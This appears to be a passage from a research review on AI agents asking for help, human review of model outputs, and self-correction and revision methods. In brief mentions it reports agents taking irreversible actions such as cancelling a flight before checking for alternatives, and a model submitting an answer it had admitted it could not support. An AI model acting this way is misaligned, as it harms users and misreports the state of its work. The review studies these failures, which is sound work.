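| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse than the other columns do, because an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of catching each of four gaps would catch all four in 41% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent could almost never fill by guessing, so the results don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests.

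Most gaps became visible only after work began, so asking questions only at the start is not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could ask questions while working, but 11% when it had to ask them from the task description alone. Noticing a problem is also not enough to prevent a bad answer. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

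Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B with a reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including the type it hadn't trained on.

Asking late can be as bad as not asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for an agent that chose at random. Some agents detected the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo, such as canceling a traveler's flight before finding that there was no suitable replacement.

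Newer models also ask too rarely, and often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out part of what they want. On requests for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the agents phrased their questions well but often failed to recognize that they needed to ask one.

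An agent that asked for help at every sign of trouble would waste people's time. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of agents using websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps, so the researchers recommend intervening only when an agent is unlikely to fix the error itself. This is sensible when the screen shows that something has gone wrong, but an agent that has drawn a bad conclusion from two studies gets no such signal.

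An agent can also keep searching instead of asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyze this choice for several agents that share one busy person. Let *p* now be the chance that the available records contain the missing information, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ*]

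If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21%, the third 14% and the fourth 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there, until asking a person becomes the better choice.

An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. But every question delays other agents' questions. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always best. Their own policy estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers are always right, which may be reasonable when the question is about the user's own preferences, but not when the person is judging a draft.

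### How many errors does a review catch?

Suppose a person reviews only the answers that a model has flagged. An error then gets through if the model doesn't flag it or if the reviewer doesn't recognize it:

share of errors caught = flag's recall × reviewer's detection rate

The detection rate is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer recognizes. Gemma 3 27B flagged 32% of its wrong trivia answers. If a reviewer recognized an assumed 70% of those, the two together would catch about 22% of the errors (0.32 × 0.7). A reviewer who recognized all of them would raise that to 32%. At the assumed rate, of 245 wrong answers in 1,000, the model would flag 78, the reviewer would catch about 55, and 190 would get through.

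Flagging more answers would catch more errors, but reviewing them would take longer. By the earlier estimate, removing Gemma's tendency to approve its own answers would raise recall to about 80%, and the same reviewer would then catch 56% of the errors. They would have to check about 345 flagged answers instead of 93, which at five minutes each would take about 29 hours instead of 8.

Longer hours may also make the reviewer less accurate. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. This is a rise in false alarms, not in missed cancers. In a simple image-labeling task, Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

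Their own method adjusts to such changes by basing the choice to defer partly on the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions. It outperformed standard learning to defer, but the experts in these experiments were simulated. In real use, someone would have to verify the expert's decisions to build that record, and for a research conclusion that could take years.

### Explanations, sources and passages

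A 70% detection rate may be too high. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time. Some of its replies included an explanation, links to three sources, or both, and others included neither. Each person saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

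| Theta's reply contained | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was very high partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

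Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who choose to check may also be more careful in other ways, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. These sources were real and mostly accurate. Onweller and colleagues found that many links in AI research reports don't support the claims they accompany, and such links would probably help less.

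Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in particular explanations, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

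The best display also depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would answer correctly about 74% of the time when shown both an explanation and sources, and 69% when shown sources alone. But sources alone look better for a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task closer to checking a literature review. They divided 162 people into three groups of 54 and asked them to check 15 facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, and the third saw an explanation written by a model.

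The published averages don't include detection rates, but they imply the approximate rates below if exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

| Reviewer saw | Average time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong facts detected (estimate) | Right facts rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
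| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but people who read explanations detected far fewer of the wrong facts and were just as confident as the others. With a flag that has 32% recall, people detecting errors at these rates would catch about 24%, 26% and 13% of all errors.

The experiment was a hard test for explanations because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each fact, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes argued against the wrong facts instead. A model that argued both sides might mislead people less. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people with the full text judged significantly more accurately than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers checking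 a list or summary should therefore be able to open the whole document.

### Doubt without action

People can distrust an answer and still use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. In its review of 18 studies, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its advice on diagnoses. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, but there is little evidence on this so far.

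*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between experts' doubts and their actions. Its interface splits an answer into claims, matches each one to evidence from the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and findings the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it for one task and an ordinary interface with source quotations for another. In each task, they edited a 300-word draft by a language model, either a synthesis of four papers on Mars missions or a defense of one of those papers against likely criticism.

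With the claim-evidence display, the researchers' average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the draft. Reliance, measured from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes, was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with the claim-evidence display. Usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new display left people with less time and attention for editing.

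This measure of reliance counts changed words, not corrected errors. Removing "prevents strokes" from a 300-word draft would barely affect it, although that might be the most important correction. The study also excluded 12 of its 38 participants for reasons such as rushing or slow software. It therefore does not establish whether the display helped people find errors.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

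Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's justification helps a reader judge its answer. They call it balanced verifiability. A rater judges each answer without the justification, and a rater then judges it with the justification. The verdicts without it sort the answers into four groups, as in this example with invented results:

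| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 40% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 80% |
| Right | Rejected | 70% |
| Right | Accepted | 90% |

Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four rates in the last column:

*v*_bal = ¼(0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.70

Because the score weights the groups equally, a rater can't score well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, that rater is also right 90% of the time but scores only ¼(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, no better than guessing.

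The main experiments used language models as raters. To check the models' ratings, Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. The models' ratings agreed moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

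More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters had more trouble judging these models' wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. Another possible reason is that stronger models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors are also harder to spot.

Rewriting justifications in simpler language or numbered steps didn't reliably help, and neither did adding expressions of doubt where the model's confidence was low. Two methods that added information did:

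- **Comparing answers.** A model compared each justification with alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores in mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08 but had no consistent effect on factual questions.
- **Checking facts.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in a justification, and a model rewrote the justification with notes on the doubtful ones. This raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

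The fact-checking method relies on a stronger model, so some of its benefit probably comes from passing that model's verdict on to the rater.

### What a reviewer should see

These studies favor showing the reviewer the claim and the exact passages behind it, including any that contradict it, before showing the model's argument. A link to the full document should be available, especially for a conclusion that combines several sources. For the stroke claim, the screen might contain:

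| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The drug prevents strokes." |
| Passage from source A | The drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial. |
| Passage from source B | People with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes. |
| Task | Select the passage that reports strokes among people who took the drug, or choose "none". |
| After the reviewer answers | The model's argument, the reason for the flag and any disagreement between checkers |

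A specific task is harder to approve without reading than a request to confirm the whole draft, and it turns a vague doubt into something the reviewer can check. Withholding the reason for the flag until the reviewer has finished gives them a chance to disagree with a false alarm. Nobody appears to have tested this exact combination. A team could test it by planting a few known errors among the drafts, and could then replace the assumed 70% detection rate with a measured one.

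## Does revising an answer make it better?

Revision improves an answer only if the model fixes more errors than it introduces. Models usually manage this when they get new evidence, though they can also damage correct claims. When a model only rereads its own work, the result depends mainly on how easy the answer is to check and how good the first attempt was.

### The accuracy formula

Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before revision. A right answer survives with probability 1 − *h*, where *h* is the harm rate, and a wrong one becomes right with probability *r*, the repair rate. So

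new accuracy = *A*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)*r*

Subtracting *A* leaves a change of (1 − *A*)*r* − *Ah*. Revision therefore helps only if

*r* / *h* > *A* / (1 − *A*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers for every incorrect one. At 50% accuracy it is 1, so the repair rate only has to exceed the harm rate. At 90% it is 9, so the repair rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate.

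*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports on five models that reconsidered their own answers without any new information. Claude Haiku 4.5 was at first right on 35.0% of the multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Revision fixed 12.75% of all its answers and broke 13.25%, so accuracy slipped to 34.5%. Revision therefore fixed 19.6% of the answers that were wrong (*r* = 12.75/65.0) and broke 37.9% of those that were right (*h* = 13.25/35.0).

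The table also includes two more of Haiku's results and two from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open models.

| Model and test | *A* | *r* | *h* | *r*/*h* | *A*/(1 − *A*) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | no limit | 3.1 | +17.9 points |
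| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.21 | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 points |

In a satisfiability problem, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires plugging them into the formula. Haiku corrected 17.9% of all its answers on this test and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

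The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it had many more of them to begin with. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku gave up about three-quarters of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose slightly. The gain could be due to chance, and Haiku was probably guessing at first, since it gave up right answers so readily.

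Across three tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and test. Five differently worded requests to revise, tried with 11 models, all lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral request lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to change the answer turned more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Revising from evidence

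RARR, a system that Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built on Google's PaLM model, is an early method for revising a finished answer with outside evidence. It has four steps:

1. **Ask questions.** The model turns the draft into questions about its checkable details. If the draft has a sleeper's nose switching nostrils every 45 minutes, one question is how often nostrils switch.
2. **Retrieve.** The software searches the web for each question, opens five pages and keeps the most relevant passage of four sentences.
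3. **Test agreement.** The model works out what answer the draft implies (45 minutes) and what answer the passage implies (two hours), then compares them.
4. **Edit.** If the two disagree, the model finds the words at fault and changes only those.

RARR then attaches up to five passages to the revised text as evidence.

Searching with questions helps because a search for the draft's own wording tends to find pages that agree with it. One draft named California as the top peach-producing state. A search for that sentence found an article repeating the claim, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina. The agreement test prevents needless edits. Without it, RARR used a general passage about ships' ballast water spreading species to rewrite a sentence about starfish, changing the cause from ocean currents to ballast water.

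Gao and colleagues scored each revision in two ways. Attribution, *a*, is the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, as judged by people. Preservation, *p*, is zero if the revision changes what the draft set out to do. Otherwise it is

*p* = max(1 − characters edited / length of the draft, 0)

Either score is easy to game alone. An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a copy of any web page, and perfect preservation by doing nothing. They therefore combine the two with the harmonic mean:

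*F* = 2*ap* / (*a* + *p*)

The copied page has *a* = 1 and *p* = 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The table shows the results for PaLM's answers to factual questions.

| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9% |

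EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, improved attribution, but often by cutting the answer to a single sentence. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, tended to change the answer's style. Both had low preservation scores, which isn't surprising because neither was designed for this task.

More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR revised the answers, partly because it usually keeps claims for which it finds no evidence. Light editing could do much better, since the researchers kept 88% of the text when they revised 30 of the answers by hand until the evidence supported everything.

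RARR also introduced new errors. It changed a television series' network from NBC to MeTV after finding a page that advertised reruns. It also corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. A stronger model would probably avoid these mistakes, but RARR's design makes errors like the second more likely because it checks one detail at a time and has no step for revising the inferences that depend on that detail.

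### Revising the drug answer

RARR would probably leave "The drug prevents strokes" unchanged. If its search found only sources A and B, neither would contradict the draft, so the editing step would not run. A system that checks for support would flag the claim, and the model would then need to find the strongest claim the sources support.

| Possible revision | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The drug may prevent strokes." | Almost any drug may. A reader could take this as a sign that someone had tested it. |
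| "The drug lowers blood pressure, which reduces the risk of stroke." | It still turns an association into a cause and extends an eight-week result indefinitely. |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial." | Supported, but it drops source B and doesn't address strokes. |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure over eight weeks. In a separate study, people with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes, but neither study tested whether the drug prevents strokes." | None. It keeps both findings and identifies the missing evidence. |

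Adding "may" to a claim makes it less confident but doesn't correct the faulty inference behind it.

The good revision would get a preservation score (*p*) of zero from RARR, because it adds more than 150 characters to a 26-character sentence. RARR would also discard this revision, because it rejects very large edits to stop the model from rewriting everything. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores penalize the heavy changes a badly flawed draft needs. For research conclusions, a better measure of preservation would be the share of supported claims that survive the revision, regardless of the revision's length.

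The model must also revise whatever depends on the claim. If the next sentence recommends the drug to people at risk of stroke, that recommendation is no longer supported, and the model must remove it too.

### Chain-of-Verification, CRITIC and FactCorrector

Later methods differ mainly in what the model consults before it revises.

| Method | What the model consults | How it revises |
|---|---|---|
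| Chain-of-Verification (2023) | Its own answers to checking questions | It answers the questions without seeing the draft, then compares |
| CRITIC (2023) | Search results or another tool | It searches, revises and repeats, then picks the most plausible answer |
| FactCorrector (2026) | Passages for and against each claim | It rewrites the answer using a list of the claims judged false or unverified |

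Chain-of-Verification uses no outside information, so it is a form of intrinsic self-correction. Hiding the draft keeps the model from repeating it. The method suits answers that break into separate parts, such as a list of politicians born in New York, since checking one politician's birthplace is easier than producing the whole list. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on reasoning problems. The check identified 59% of wrong answers, compared with 55% for an ordinary request to check the work, with no increase in false alarms.

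*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, searches for passages about each, and estimates how likely each passage is to entail or contradict a claim. It combines these estimates in a graph to calculate the probability that each claim is true. Claims below 50% count as false, and claims at exactly 50% count as unverified. The model receives both lists, along with the passages related to the false claims, and rewrites the answer. Unlike RARR, the system is supposed to remove claims it can't verify.

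The researchers tried this on answers to questions from a Reddit forum, half of which another model had written to contain errors. Averaged over four models, the share of supported claims rose from 71% to 92%. Asking the same models to rewrite the answers from their own knowledge raised it to 88%, so the search added only about four percentage points. The program that scored the answers also supplied FactCorrector's feedback, which gives the method an advantage. If the program misjudges a passage, the rewrite will follow the mistaken feedback and score higher for doing so.

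A small human evaluation of 30 answers is more informative. The answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims and preserved 60.9% of the right ones, so per answer it fixed about 1.6 wrong claims and failed to fully preserve about 1.7 right ones. The revised answers may still be better overall, because some of those right claims survived in part and deleting a claim does less damage than making it false. But damaging anywhere near 39% of the right claims would be unacceptable in an answer that was mostly right to begin with.

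Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested the methods on 100 true claims, each paired with passages for and against it. Because the claims were true, any change of meaning counts as harm. A language model judged whether the meaning had changed.

| Method | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 13% | 40% | 22% |
| CRITIC | 59% | 69% | 80% |
| The model's own knowledge | 70% | 83% | 83% |

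Some of these changes may be harmless additions. Even so, asking a model to correct a true sentence seems risky, and much riskier when it has no evidence to consult. CRITIC did badly partly because the models often failed to follow its instructions.

### Can a model improve its answer just by rereading it?

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether revising an answer improves it. The first reports, from that year, were encouraging. A method called RCI appeared to raise accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

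Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these gains depended on the answer key. The software compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as the model was right. Right answers were therefore never revised, which made *h* zero by design. Even a model that picked another option at random would improve under that rule. The table compares results with and without the key.

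| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised once, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half when it was asked to look for problems in its answers. The wrong options there often sound relevant, so the request may push the model to switch to one of them. GPT-4 got only five to eight fewer questions right out of 200, and that drop could be partly chance.

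Huang and colleagues found two other faults in the early studies. In one test, models had to write text using a set of required words, but they got the full instructions only at the revision stage. Revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision and 75.1% after it. The second fault was comparing methods that use several responses with a single answer. Having copies of a model debate a problem improved on a single answer, but when both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

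A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that many studies had either leaked the right answer to the model or started from a needlessly weak first attempt. It identified no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction under fair conditions, except on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. Kamoi and colleagues also object to using RARR as evidence that revision improves a model's best answer, because the model could have searched before writing its first draft.

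Later results were more favorable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench and found the largest gains on difficult questions. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the software read the answers, and revision may simply have fixed that problem. Self-Refine's gains were smaller on GSM8K (5.3 points) and CommonSenseQA (1.1 points).

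The same suspicion applies to the 25.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B in the first table. Zhang recorded a starting accuracy of 17.4% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured about 82% for that model on a sample of the same problems.

CorrectBench gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the Reflexion method both with and without outside tools. The changes are averages over several models.

| Test | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
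|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | −11.2 points | +7.2 points |
| CommonSenseQA | −16.1 points | +2.3 points |
| GSM8K | −18.8 points | +3.4 points |

Reflexion was designed to use tools, so removing them may have hurt it more than it would hurt other methods. Chain-of-Verification did well without tools. On three difficult tests, it fixed 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and broke 7.5% of the right ones, while RARR fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%.

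Stav and colleagues provide the best evidence that easy checking makes self-correction work. On the satisfiability problems, all five of their models improved, by 3 to 30 points, and revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, the gains were larger on task types that two language models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation of 0.65). But they compared revision only with a single first answer, so a majority vote over several answers might have done as well with the same amount of computation.

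Differences in test conditions explain most of this disagreement. Revision can't do harm in tests that use the answer key. A poor first attempt leaves plenty to repair. *h* stays close to zero on problems that a model can check reliably. On ordinary questions with a well-written first prompt, a model that rereads its work is about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it.

A literature review falls between these cases. The model already has sources A and B, so it could notice without new information that neither tested the drug against strokes. Yet in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, models clearly improved their research reports only after receiving the full text of the cited documents.

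### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. On 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek's chat model answered 94% correctly and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and fixed 45 of its 168 errors (27%), while Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

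Three more corrections by DeepSeek would have closed the gap with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Li also reports that DeepSeek made more logic and interpretation errors and fewer arithmetic errors, but the models classified their own errors, and the published percentages for DeepSeek can't come from 30 cases. Even a real difference wouldn't show that DeepSeek's errors were deeper, because a strong model fails mostly on hard problems. A fair test would compare repair rates on the same problems.

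Results from newer models are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate on BBEH of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested. It corrected about 9% of its errors on the open-ended questions, the lowest rate of the five, but 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the second highest.

The accuracy formula already explains why strong models tend to gain little from revision. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems in Zhang's tests. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 errors and spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers, but that came to 31, so it ended up four worse. (A length limit cut off its reasoning on many of the problems, so an unrestricted run might turn out differently.)

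### Models don't always use correct feedback

Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote short texts under rules that a program could check exactly, such as a required word count or a word that had to appear in a certain position. After each draft, the program listed every violation. The models had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once.

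Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the best models have nearly solved this task. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft didn't explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both started from Qwen3 14B's drafts on the word-count task, Llama fixed 84.6% and Qwen fixed 15.8%.

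Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of rule, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four. Deleting the earlier conversation made two models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points.

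Accepting a factual correction is different from following a word count. *Feedback Friction* (2025) comes closer to testing this by giving models criticism written with access to the right answer. It reports that they often kept their wrong answers anyway. The paper rules out several explanations, including the models' confidence and their familiarity with the data, but doesn't find the cause. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

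Simple, decisive evidence seems to work better. In Bronder's test, Qwen3-32B corrected all 33 of its errors after receiving the one missing value. A reviewer's comment on a literature review is rarely that simple. If the reviewer writes only "This conclusion is too strong," the model has to work out which words to change. The reviewer can instead identify the missing evidence, for example by writing "Neither source counted strokes among people who took the drug."

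Finding the first mistake also helps. Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning in separate steps, identify the first faulty step and start again from there. When the software alerted the models to a wrong answer, they reached the right one 2.7 times as often when they restarted before the first error as when they left it in place.

### When to stop revising

The condition for revision to help can also be written as a limit on accuracy:

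*A* < *r* / (*r* + *h*)

Above this break-even accuracy, revising every answer does more harm than good. The break-even accuracy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CorrectBench is about 84% with Chain-of-Verification and 91% with RARR. If *r* and *h* stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move accuracy toward the break-even value but not past it. Haiku's break-even accuracy on the BBEH questions is 34%, so it could keep changing its answers indefinitely without getting any better.

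In practice, the rates may get worse over repeated rounds. Samanta and colleagues had eight models check and correct their own reasoning for several rounds, releasing an answer once the model judged it correct. With each round, the models flagged a larger share of the remaining wrong answers but became much worse at recognizing right ones. Part of this decline comes from the procedure, which releases easily recognized right answers in the first round and leaves those the model has already doubted. Later rounds still put right answers at greater risk. Overall, the process fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones, for a break-even accuracy of about 73%.

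Revising only flagged answers can work better than revising all of them. Suppose that when a model revises its answers, it fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 20% of the right ones. Gemma 3 27B got 755 of every 1,000 trivia questions right, so revising everything would fix about 74 answers and break 151. Revising only the 93 answers it had flagged, 78 of which were wrong, would fix about 23 and break 3. The actual break rate might be higher for flagged answers, since the model flagged them as doubtful, but it would have to be about five times the fix rate to cancel the benefit.

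Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on a test of causal reasoning, the classifier blocked all the useful revisions, which lost a gain of 28 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that the test questions were separate from those used for training.

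A sensible system would stop in any of these cases:

- **The evidence supports every claim.** Further rewriting can only do harm.
- **The new draft scores no better than the last.** FactCorrector then keeps the earlier version, although this protects the answer only as well as the scoring program can judge it.
- **The model repeats an earlier draft.** It needs different feedback, another model or a person.
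- **The latest search found nothing new.** The model should narrow the claim to what the sources support, or delete it.

If a search finds no trial that counted strokes, that is a reason to release the narrower version of the drug answer and mention that no such trial was found. Asking the model to reconsider might lead it to put "prevents strokes" back in.

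## Can training make a model report its own unsupported claims?

Training can make a model decline to answer questions it would probably get wrong, state its confidence more accurately and report shortcuts it took. There is much less evidence that training can make a model flag a conclusion it has mistakenly treated as supported by its sources.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained to score well learns to guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit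 for admitting uncertainty. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search doesn't settle the answer.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. Suppose the test's designer wants an answer only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

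*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *q* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | Answer |
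| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |

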